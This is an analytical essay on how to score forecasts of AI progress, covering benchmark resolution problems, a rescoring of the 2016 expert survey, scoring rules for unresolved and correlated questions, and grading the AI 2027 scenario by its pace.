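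Unpublished or overlooked results also distort the record. The survey listed 35% as the best score on Cybench, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which the organisers didn't know. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and cut the final error from 20 points to 10. Respondents had also expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tasks, so a low forecast could reflect beliefs about what companies would publish rather than what their models could do.

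The RE-Bench question covered the "original 7" tasks, but the final figure of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five. Its scores on the other two are unknown. Scoring 0.6 on both, roughly the best average from 2024, would have made its overall score 0.98, while scoring 1.5 on both would have made it 1.24. Traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on ranges such as 0.8–1.0, 1.0–1.2 and 1.2–1.4 in *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, so the two missing tasks could have changed which bet won. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had tested them.

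### Tests that change before the deadline

When Epoch AI first published the survey results, it reported an outcome of 66.3% for OSWorld. It later corrected this to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Epoch AI still describes the forecast as "fairly close", which fitted the old figure better. A yes-or-no forecast that some model would pass 70% would have changed from wrong to right.

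Even the corrected number is hard to compare with the starting point, because the maintainers of OSWorld keep editing the benchmark. An update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Respondents' forecasts were in effect scored against a different test from the one they had made predictions about.

A new version of a benchmark that keeps the old name can mislead people even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives its score on OSWorld 2.0 as 72.6%. The previous model had scored 65.7% on the same version. But 72.6% happens to match the 2025 outcome, so someone who plotted both on one chart would conclude that AI had made no progress at using computers in nine months.

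Benchmarks can also fall out of use. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Anyone who had already forecast the best score for the end of that year would have to rely on results from whoever still ran the test, and those results might not include some of the strongest models.

OpenAI replaced the framework behind its risk ratings in April 2025. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved "yes" under the old framework. The new one tracked biological and chemical risks together, left out radiological and nuclear risks, and dropped persuasion. In their mid-year update, the organisers expected to leave the remaining questions, on persuasion and weapons, unresolved. By the end of the year they had marked the weapons question "yes". Epoch AI reasoned that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of meaningfully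 helping people with only basic training to create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat.

| How to treat the last two questions | Brier score of the median forecasts |
|---|---|
| Leave both out, as planned in mid-2025 | 0.14 |
| Weapons "yes", persuasion left out, as finally decided | 0.26 |
| Both "no", because OpenAI never reported either rating in those words | 0.13 |

The final decision is defensible, since the question was about danger and the danger had risen. But it changes the forecasters' score from clearly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, to slightly worse.

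### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores it by how few actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about this in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official setup had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work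 out the game again. It also cut off the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

(The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but it can't be the standard one.)

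A forecast that some model will score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of November 2026 resolves to yes on the adapted setup, where all four models in the table pass, but to no on the standard setup, where even the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, falls nearly 9 points short. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance gets a squared error of 0.04 on the adapted setup and 0.64 on the standard one. The leading company also changes, from OpenAI on the adapted setup to Anthropic on the standard one.

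There are good arguments for each setup. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies fairly, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them that way. ARC Prize's own results give OpenAI some support. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort tested, but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup. This suggests that the model could work out the games with little reasoning effort, and that the standard setup largely tested how well it took notes. Higher spending doesn't explain the better scores on the adapted setup, since its best run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost $26,000.

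The adapted score is therefore better evidence of what the model can do in use, and the standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions. If a forecaster wrote "above 90%" without naming a setup when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the standard score is the more natural reading, because ARC Prize only began reporting both in September. A scorer should still publish the adapted score alongside it.

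Comparing scores from different setups is harder to defend. ARC Prize's results page lists one figure per model, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. That 92-point jump reflects both a better model and a more generous setup. On the standard setup alone, the score rose 55 points, which is still very large.

### Which way each cause biases the verdict

| Cause | Usual effect on the verdict | What a question writer can do |
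|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score overstates ability, so forecasts of fast progress look too good | Use unpublished tasks, or a new parallel test |
| Training aimed at the test | The same | Ask about the score and about real use in separate questions |
| Faulty questions | The score understates ability, so forecasts of fast progress look too bold | Audit a sample first and estimate the highest achievable score |
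| Test setup | Either way: extra attempts raise scores, and lost memory lowers them | Name the setup, number of attempts and budget |
| Unreported results | The recorded best is too low, so forecasts of fast progress look too bold | Name who will run the test, and on which models |
| Changed or withdrawn tests | Either way | Keep a dated copy of the test and name a substitute |

These effects can cancel out, as contamination and faulty questions may partly have done on SWE-bench Verified, but a scorer can't assume they do. The starting figure needs the same scrutiny as the final one. If it is too low, as on Cybench, forecasters who extrapolate from it will seem to have underestimated AI, and if it is too high, as with o3, they will seem to have overestimated AI.

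A rule about contamination also needs a method for adjusting scores and a deadline for corrections. Under the survey's OSWorld question, as copied on Manifold, the organisers will adjust or disqualify scores if there is evidence that contamination substantially raised them, but the question doesn't specify how to calculate the adjustment. Such evidence can also arrive late, as when OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified nearly eight weeks after the survey's closing date. A question writer could allow corrections for, say, three months and then make the result final.

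Whoever resolves the questions and chooses the scoring method should preferably have no forecast at stake. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did both for the 2025 survey, so he agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity removes the temptation to look good in public, but using an outside judge would remove more of the potential bias.

Even a carefully worded question can't be scored as written if the results it needs don't exist. The RE-Bench question named all seven tasks, but the organisers had to settle it with five. For a benchmark that few people run, the best precaution may be to set aside money at the start to test the leading models on the closing date.

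## Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored 32 forecasts from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Benchmark forecasts come with a test that somebody runs, but hardly anyone had run a test for these. The survey has a good reputation. Alexander wrote in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody had predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who were asked to. The survey's median answers are public, so anyone can repeat Levermore's arithmetic and check how far it supports that reputation.

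### "Feasible" and "publicly done"

The survey went to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of 1,634 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that each of the 32 milestones went to a random subset of respondents, in some cases as few as 24. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

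AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full definition of "feasible". A task was feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get it done in less than a year if it chose to, and respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition keeps commercial interest out of a question about capability, but it makes the forecast very hard to resolve, because nobody can observe what a lab could have done.

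Levermore therefore checked whether an AI system had publicly done each task by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. To allow for the year in the definition, he compared the results with the researchers' forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. A public success shows that a task was feasible, but some tasks may have been feasible without one, so his count of feasible tasks is probably too low.

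The median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* within six years, but AI didn't do so in that time. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that academic groups, which have less computing power, had won the yearly competition most often. Perhaps no large company had tried. The competition's organisers thought instead that the task wasn't yet feasible, because deep learning was poorly suited to it. If the organisers were right, the forecast was wrong, but if large companies just hadn't tried, it may have been right. In their own 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which a scorer can check.

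Levermore counted 10 milestones met, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, against about 9 expected. He also tested how shifting the forecasts would change their Brier score of 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.26 (0.27 in one place in his text) if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. This supported his verdict that the experts had done "a fairly good job".

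### From three dates to one probability

The survey didn't ask for a probability at 5.5 years, so Levermore had to derive one. For "write good Python code", the median respondent gave a 10% chance at 3 years, 50% at 10 years and 90% at 20 years. Levermore rounded down to the last probability already reached, which was 10%. Linear interpolation instead draws a straight line between the two nearest points:

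$$p(5.5) = 0.10 + (0.50 - 0.10) \times \frac{5.5 - 3}{10 - 3} \approx 0.24$$

Levermore judged that AI had met this milestone, so the squared errors are as follows.

| Conversion | Probability at 5.5 years | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 |
| Linear interpolation | 24% | 0.57 |

The straight line is also a guess, because the answers show only that the probability was between 10% and 50%. The squared error could therefore be anything from 0.25 to 0.81. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, which is better when the individual answers are available.

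Levermore warned that his rounding unfairly penalised the researchers, and for Python it did. But interpolating instead doesn't improve the score over all 32 milestones, which is 0.213 with rounding and 0.216 with interpolation (taking the probability at the time of the survey as zero). Interpolation reduces the error on milestones that happened but increases it on those that didn't, such as *Angry Birds*, where it raises the forecast from 50% to 80% and the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64.

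The conversion matters more for the expected number of milestones. The rounded probabilities add up to 6.8, which would make the researchers look too cautious, since 10 milestones were met. The interpolated probabilities add up to 9.2, close to the 9 that Levermore estimated by eye.

### What remains of "fairly good"

Levermore's verdict looks weaker beside a constant forecast at the rate that actually occurred, 10 in 32, which scores

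$$\frac{10}{32} \times \frac{22}{32} \approx 0.215$$

and so matches the researchers. Nobody knew that rate in 2016, but a forecaster didn't need to know it exactly.

| Constant forecast for every milestone | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% ("no change") | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.23 |
| 31% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.30 |

Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks could have done about as well as the researchers by guessing that AI would manage between a fifth and two-fifths of them. The researchers still deserve some credit for their sense of the overall pace, since a forecast of "no change" did much worse.

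But the researchers' forecast of the overall pace was accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. Levermore said that AI had progressed faster than they expected at text and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. Summing the interpolated probabilities shows how large these errors were.

| Type of milestone | Number | Expected | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, essays, fiction and code | 7 | 2.1 | 5 |
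| Playing games and controlling robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 15 | 3.0 | 4 |

Forecasts whose total was nearly perfect would have misled a reader in 2016 who wanted to know whether office work or warehouse work would change first. Grouping the milestones after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

Levermore found some evidence that the researchers knew which milestones would come first. When he randomly reassigned their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. He did this only once, and the result was worse than the average over all possible reassignments, which is 0.27. That average is still clearly worse than 0.21, so the researchers' ordering contained some information. But it didn't contain enough to justify how far apart they set their probabilities, so they didn't beat a constant forecast.

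The test of shifting all the dates is also less decisive than it looks. With interpolation, the score is 0.23 if every date is 1.5 times further away and 0.25 if every date is 1.5 times closer. The original dates still score best, but changing one or two verdicts could erase their lead.

### How much one verdict moves the score

Levermore first published a score of 0.19 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. According to a note added two days later, he revised the score to 0.21 after changing his mind about two milestones. He now thought that AI had not beaten the best *StarCraft 2* players, but that it could explain its moves in computer games. The number of milestones he counted as achieved therefore stayed at ten.

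All of the change in the score came from the milestone about explaining moves. The *StarCraft 2* forecast was 50%, so its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the average across the 32 forecasts by 0.025. Under Levermore's rounding, 24 of the 32 forecasts are 10%, and reversing the verdict on any of them changes the score by the same amount.

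Several of those verdicts are open to dispute. Levermore marked the high-school history essay milestone as not met because he could find no essay written entirely by AI that had earned high marks. This surprised commenters because ChatGPT was already out. One commenter asked ChatGPT for an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, which a history teacher graded 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore also marked the Atari games milestone as not met, but Zhang and colleagues counted it as met in 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark.

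The Python milestone, which Levermore scored "yes", could also be scored "no". Its wording supposes that the system "is given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but language models had been trained on a great deal of public code, including sorting programs. The "yes" is right only if "given" refers to the request and not to the training data.

| Verdicts | Milestones met | Researchers' Brier score | Constant forecast at the rate that occurred |
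|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's revised verdicts | 10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Essay also met | 11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Essay and Atari also met | 12 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Python not met | 9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Python and explaining moves not met | 8 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The researchers would therefore beat the constant forecast under strict judging but lose to it under generous judging. Generous judging is probably closer to the question they answered, because "feasible" is a generous standard.

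An earlier check by Zhang and colleagues was even stricter. They calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected 3.9 milestones to be met by January 2022, and found that two of them, Atari and poker, had been. They compared only 18 of the milestones in detail, which may explain part of the difference from Levermore's totals. They wrote that essays, factual questions and reading aloud might already be feasible, but that to their knowledge nobody had tested recent language models on those exact tasks. Levermore judged the milestones 13 months later, after ChatGPT's release, and counted factual questions as met.

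### Asking for a year or for a probability

Levermore used only the answers from people who had been given probabilities and asked for years. Another group was given years and asked for probabilities. The choice of question has a large effect on the answers, called a framing effect, even though the two questions are logically equivalent. Asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to compose a top-forty song, the median respondent said ten years. Asked for the chance within ten years, the median respondent in the other group said 27.5%. If such a song was feasible by mid-2026, the squared errors are 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.53 for the second. If not, they are 0.25 and 0.08.

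AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. Levermore doubted this after looking at ten milestones. When the two groups are compared at ten years on all 32 milestones, interpolating where necessary, the group asked for probabilities was more pessimistic on 23, the same on 5 and more optimistic on 4. In total, the group asked for years expected about 18 milestones to be feasible by mid-2026, and the group asked for probabilities expected about 13. If a scorer finds that 18 were feasible, the first group was right and the second underestimated the number by more than a quarter, even though both are random halves of the same population.

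No one knows which framing produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues averaged the two. Levermore's verdicts allow a rough comparison. Drawing a straight line from zero in 2016 to each ten-year probability gives 5.5-year forecasts that score 0.20, slightly better than the 0.216 of the group he scored. The difference is smaller than the effect of one disputed verdict, so it doesn't show which framing is better.

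The effect is much larger for distant events. The survey asked some people when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance within twenty years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. If both happen by 2036, the squared errors will be similar, at 0.81 and almost 1, but the log scores will differ by about ten bits. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and still found a gap, with forecasts of even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. They took such effects as a sign that even the average answer to any one question isn't an accurate guide.

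A scorer must also choose how to combine the experts' answers. The original analysis of the 2016 responses about Atari put the 50% date 8.8 years away, in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues combined the same responses differently and got late 2033. Judged against Agent57, the experts' forecast was five years too late by the first method and more than thirteen years too late by the second.

### Verdicts that have changed by late 2026

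Levermore wrote in the comments that he would probably update the scoring in a year. Since then, nobody seems to have published a full rescoring of the 2016 survey or a full scoring of its 2022 or 2023 successors. This is a pity, because the earliest date the other half of the respondents were asked about, ten years after the survey, arrived in mid-2026, and their forecasts for that date can now be scored without interpolation.

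A task that a lab completed in November 2026 counts as feasible in June 2026, because "feasible" means that a lab could complete the task in less than a year. At least three of Levermore's 22 negative verdicts now look out of date.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | Chance given within ten years | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay with high marks | 2023 | 25% | Met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | Almost certainly feasible |
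| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 5% | Feasible, unless the wording is read strictly |

Levermore himself said soon after his post that GPT-4 seemed to meet the criteria for the essay. The evidence for the Putnam is indirect but strong. AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 it was solving research problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

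The theorem milestone is harder to judge because the system has to work "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with the theorems. In OpenAI's October release, people had chosen the problems, and a person working with AI models settled the Riemann hypothesis. A strict scorer could wait to count the milestone as met until a system chooses its own questions. But the survey asked whether a leading lab could build such a system within a year, and after that autumn's results it is hard to argue that none could. On this reading, each of the two 5% forecasts about mathematics has a squared error of 0.90.

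Later surveys had the same blind spot to different degrees. By 2019, researchers had moved the Putnam forecast 29 years earlier, even though Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would publicly achieve it, a harder standard than feasibility. In 2023, researchers still gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems within 22 years, and of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems within 27. A 50% date of 2050 doesn't rule out success in 2026, so a fair score would need the probability they gave to success in the first three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. If the Riemann proof counts as AI's work, the two forecasts' squared errors are 0.04 and 0.49.

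Grace and colleagues kept all 32 tasks in the 2023 successor survey, whether or not they thought AI had already done them. In the 2022 successor survey, the median forecast for several tasks was still a future date, though Levermore scores those tasks as done by then. Either the respondents hadn't kept up with their field, or they understood the tasks more strictly than he did. If the latter, his verdicts can't be applied to their forecasts.

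The status of translation and reading aloud has very probably changed too, but someone would need to test both against the 2016 wording. *Angry Birds*, folding laundry and assembling Lego also need testing, because failures at these tasks don't make the news. Updating only the milestones that AI has conspicuously reached would select on the outcome and make the 2016 researchers look more pessimistic than they were. A new scorer should judge all 32 milestones again, including the ten that Levermore counted as met.

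## Putting different kinds of forecast on one scale

The 2016 survey collected dates and probabilities together, so a scorer only had to interpolate between them. Most AI forecasts give less information, and the scorer has to supply the rest.

| Form | Example | What a scorer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Christiano's 8% for Olympiad gold | Nothing beyond the resolution criteria |
| Single date | Coulom's "maybe ten years" for Go | Whether it is the middle, likeliest or latest date, and how unsure he was |
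| Range | Hassabis's two to three years for AGI | How much of the probability lies inside it |
| Trend line | Yamashita's projection of playing strength in Go | How long he expected the trend to last, and how far reality could stray from it |
| Scenario | *AI 2027* | Whether it describes the median or the likeliest course of events, and which details count |
| Bet | Kurzweil's $20,000 on the Turing test | What the stakes reveal about his probability |
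| Verdict in prose | Aschenbrenner's "extremely seriously" | Both the probability and the criteria |

These assumptions can matter more than the forecast. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about two years after Coulom's guess. Suppose Coulom meant that a win had a 50% chance of coming within ten years and was equally likely in any year until it came. The chance of a win within $t$ years is then

$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/10}$$

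which gives 13% for two years. If he instead had in mind a bell curve centred on ten years with a standard deviation of two years, the chance was about 0.003%. The log scores are −3 bits and −15 bits, and nothing in "maybe ten years" shows which is fair. For a single date, it is safer to report the error in years and leave probabilities out.

A bet reveals a limit on the probability. Someone who risks $a$ dollars to win $b$ should believe that the chance of winning is at least

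$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Taking a bet at even stakes suggests only that the bettor put their chance of winning above 50%. The winner may have believed 51% or 99%, which would give squared errors of 0.24 and 0.0001 respectively. Even the 50% limit holds only if the bettor was trying to make money, and people also bet for publicity.

### Forecasts that are not due yet

Many AI forecasts have deadlines years away, and people want to score them now. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* describes what goes wrong. If 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over that period, about two will have happened after a year. A perfect forecaster says 20% every time, and an over-optimistic one says 50%. No question can resolve to "no" until the end of the tenth year, so the optimist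 leads for nine years.

Correcting for this by counting everything that hasn't happened as a "no" for now creates the opposite bias. A third forecaster who always says 0% would get a perfect score on every event that hasn't happened yet.

| When and how the questions are scored | Says 0% | Says 20% | Says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year, settled questions only | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After 1 year, open questions treated as "no" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
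| After 10 years, all questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Under the second method, the forecaster who says "never" stays ahead until the fifth year. So early scoring can favour either people who said "soon" or people who said "never", depending on how the scorer treats unresolved questions.

Metaculus's remedy is to leave every question out until its scheduled date, even if the event has already happened. This works, but a forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040. To score it sooner, a scorer can use the probability that each forecast implied for the event happening by now. In the example, the three forecasters gave 0%, 2% and 5% to an event happening in the first year. Scored on those numbers, the perfect forecaster comes first after one year, although by a tiny margin. The drawback is that few people say how their probability is spread over time.

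Cotra's review of her ten predictions for 2026 faced this problem, since she made it in mid-August. Her probabilities imply that about five of the tasks would fall by the end of December. If she expected them to fall evenly over the year, about three should have fallen by the time of Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The actual count was between two and five, depending on how one reads the three disputed cases. Her conclusion that milestones were arriving 30–50% early would correspond to about four. It is plausible, but two or three tasks would have been no surprise at all. (If she expected most of them late in the year, the same count is stronger evidence of speed.)

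Labels such as "on track" hide the difficulty of putting settled and unsettled claims on one scale. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* posted a running scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay, with three claims on track, one wrong and two open. The essay scores zero out of one if only settled claims count, and three out of four if "on track" counts as a success.

### Different questions and different lead times

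Forecasters seldom answer the same questions, and some questions are much easier than others. A scorer can adjust for this by comparing each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. If $B$ is the forecaster's Brier score and $B_0$ is the baseline's, the usual measure is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_0}$$

where 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than the baseline. The researchers in the 2016 survey come out at about zero against a constant forecast of 31%.

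Metaculus's "peer score" compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. It is the forecaster's log score (with natural logarithms) minus the average of the others' scores, multiplied by 100. In a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting programs, one bot gave a song called "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award. The bots' median was 62%, the song won, and the bot got −383 on that question. It ranked 40th among the bots. But when Metaculus compared each bot with a team of professional forecasters, the same bot came first, partly because the professionals hadn't answered the "Rockstar" question. A ranking can depend on one question that some competitors didn't answer. When Metaculus compares two forecasters, it uses only the questions that both answered.

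Sometimes the forecasters being compared have no questions in common. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, compares them with superforecasters who answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls this a serious attempt at a real problem but points out that the comparison is still partly extrapolated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Such an adjustment is only as good as the estimate of how hard each question was, and that estimate requires either a forecaster who answered both sets or a baseline applied to both.

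Relative scores also hide shared mistakes. Cotra came third of 421 respondents in AI Digest's survey about 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast of AI revenue had been much too low. She could still rank near the top because the median respondent had also expected only about half of the actual figure. Scorers should publish the absolute error next to the rank.

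Lead time is the gap between making a forecast and learning the answer, and a longer one usually makes the question harder. In 1997, Piet Hut forecast that a computer would take a hundred years to win at Go, and in 2014, Coulom forecast ten. The win came 19 years after Hut's forecast and two years after Coulom's. Hut's error was therefore about ten times as large in years, but both men overestimated the wait by a factor of about five. The ratio is the better test of whether someone understood the pace of progress, but it exaggerates small errors when the wait is very short. A forecast of two months for an event that happens after one month is off by a factor of two, even though the error is only a month.

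None of this shows that skill carries over from short forecasts to long ones. Metaculus says that its method doesn't address whether the best forecasters on one-year questions deserve trust on hundred-year questions.

### How much thirty related questions are worth

In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The answers depended mostly on whether the disease spread, so someone who guessed right about that would get 15 good scores for one correct guess.

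Metaculus suggests giving each question in a group of $N$ logically related ones a weight of

$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}$$

Three related questions then count as 1.5, and thirty count as about 4.8. Metaculus offers this as a reasonable rule of thumb and admits that people will disagree about how closely questions are related. A standard formula from statistics provides a check. If the scores on any two of $n$ questions have correlation $\rho$, the $n$ questions contain as much information as

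$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For thirty questions, this matches Metaculus's 4.8 when the correlation is 0.18. At a correlation of 0.5, the thirty are worth fewer than two.

AI milestones may well be highly correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Under Metaculus's rule, those five results count as about two. The 32 famous mathematical problems that were solved in six months of 2026 are a more extreme example of correlated milestones.

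Weights can change a ranking. When Metaculus applied them to the 2024 tournament, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. The true differences in skill were evidently small compared with the noise. The leading bot's 95% confidence interval in the comparison with the professionals ran from −14 to 28, so it might have been better or worse than them.

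Picking the winner afterwards makes the noise more misleading. Metaculus suggests imagining 100 fair coins, each tossed five times. About three will come up heads every time. Similarly, if enough commentators make forecasts about AI, a few will have perfect records by luck.

### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might come to automate its own development in 2027. Giving it a Brier score would make little sense, since the chance of every detail coming true was always close to zero. Its authors ask how fast the world is moving along the path they described, and they express the answer as a pace multiplier, which is the observed speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. For a quantity that should have risen from a starting value $s$ to a forecast value $f$ by some date, but actually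 reached $a$, a straight line gives

$$m = \frac{a-s}{f-s}$$

The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The multiplier is therefore 2.5/13, or 0.19.

Other people judged the same forecast very differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from October 2025, used a score of 82% from late September and called the forecast "remarkably close". The score was three points short and a month late, and it came from a model that made several attempts at each task and picked the best. Commenters pointed out that a month is a long delay for a forecast made about five months ahead, and one of them calculated rates.

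| Way of measuring | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 72% to 74.5%, with 85% forecast | 0.19 |
| The same, starting from 65.4%, the highest score on the benchmark's website in April 2025 | 0.46 |
| Several attempts allowed: 12 points in six months, with 15 forecast in five | 0.67 |
| Several attempts allowed, projecting the slower pace since May until it reaches 85% | Under 0.4 |

The first row reflects the starting figure more than the speed of AI. According to one commenter, the benchmark's website listed no score above 65.4% when the scenario came out, and using that as the starting figure more than doubles the multiplier.

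In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. It averaged its 15 numerical predictions within categories, such as compute and revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the details. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because they count each prediction equally, and seven of the 15 are about compute, which grew mostly on schedule.

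The authors preferred the lower figure because they think measures of capability matter more for their timelines than compute does. Adjusting for related predictions also supports the lower figure. Under Metaculus's rule, seven related predictions count as 2.6. If the compute predictions averaged a multiplier of 1 (a guess, but consistent with the authors' description), giving them a total weight of 2.6 and the other eight predictions full weight produces 65%. The result would be 69% with an average of 0.9 and 61% with an average of 1.1.

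To turn a multiplier into a date, the authors stretch the time since April 2025:

$$\text{new date} = 2025.25 + \frac{\text{scenario date} - 2025.25}{m}$$

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places at the start of 2027 moves to the end of 2027. At 84%, it moves to about the end of April 2027, so the choice of average changes the date by seven months. Using SWE-bench alone, at 19%, would move the event to 2034.

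### What the multiplier mixes together

Some of the low multipliers result from a wrong starting point. The scenario forecast how much AI would speed up research on AI software, and in February that "uplift" had a multiplier of only 17%. A critic writing on the blog Second Thoughts (2026) took this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was failing. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower level than the authors had believed in April 2025. To use invented numbers, suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.3 at the start and 1.6 at the end, but the real figures are 1.05 and 1.35. Growth is exactly as forecast, but the multiplier is (1.35 − 1.3)/(1.6 − 1.3), or 17%. The forecast was still wrong about how fast research was already moving, but stretching its calendar by a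 factor of six would not correct that error.

A mistake in presenting a forecast can also change its score. METR's 80% time horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' April 2025 model. The graph they had shared mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and against that curve the multiplier is 0.66. The right multiplier for testing the model is 1.04, but 0.66 is the right one for judging whether the public got a good forecast, because people saw the steeper curve.

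A multiplier can also jump. Company valuations, for example, change mostly when investors buy in. In the February grading they were growing at 44% of the forecast pace, but a few months later they were about on trend, according to a comment by Eli Lifland on Second Thoughts.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again, estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as its figure. The rise from 65% doesn't cleanly measure acceleration, because the project had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions as out of date. Removing only SWE-bench, which scored 0.19, would have raised February's direct average from 75% to 79%, while removing compute predictions that were on schedule would tend to lower it. Scoring the same list of predictions on both dates would have separated faster progress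 from the effect of changing the list.

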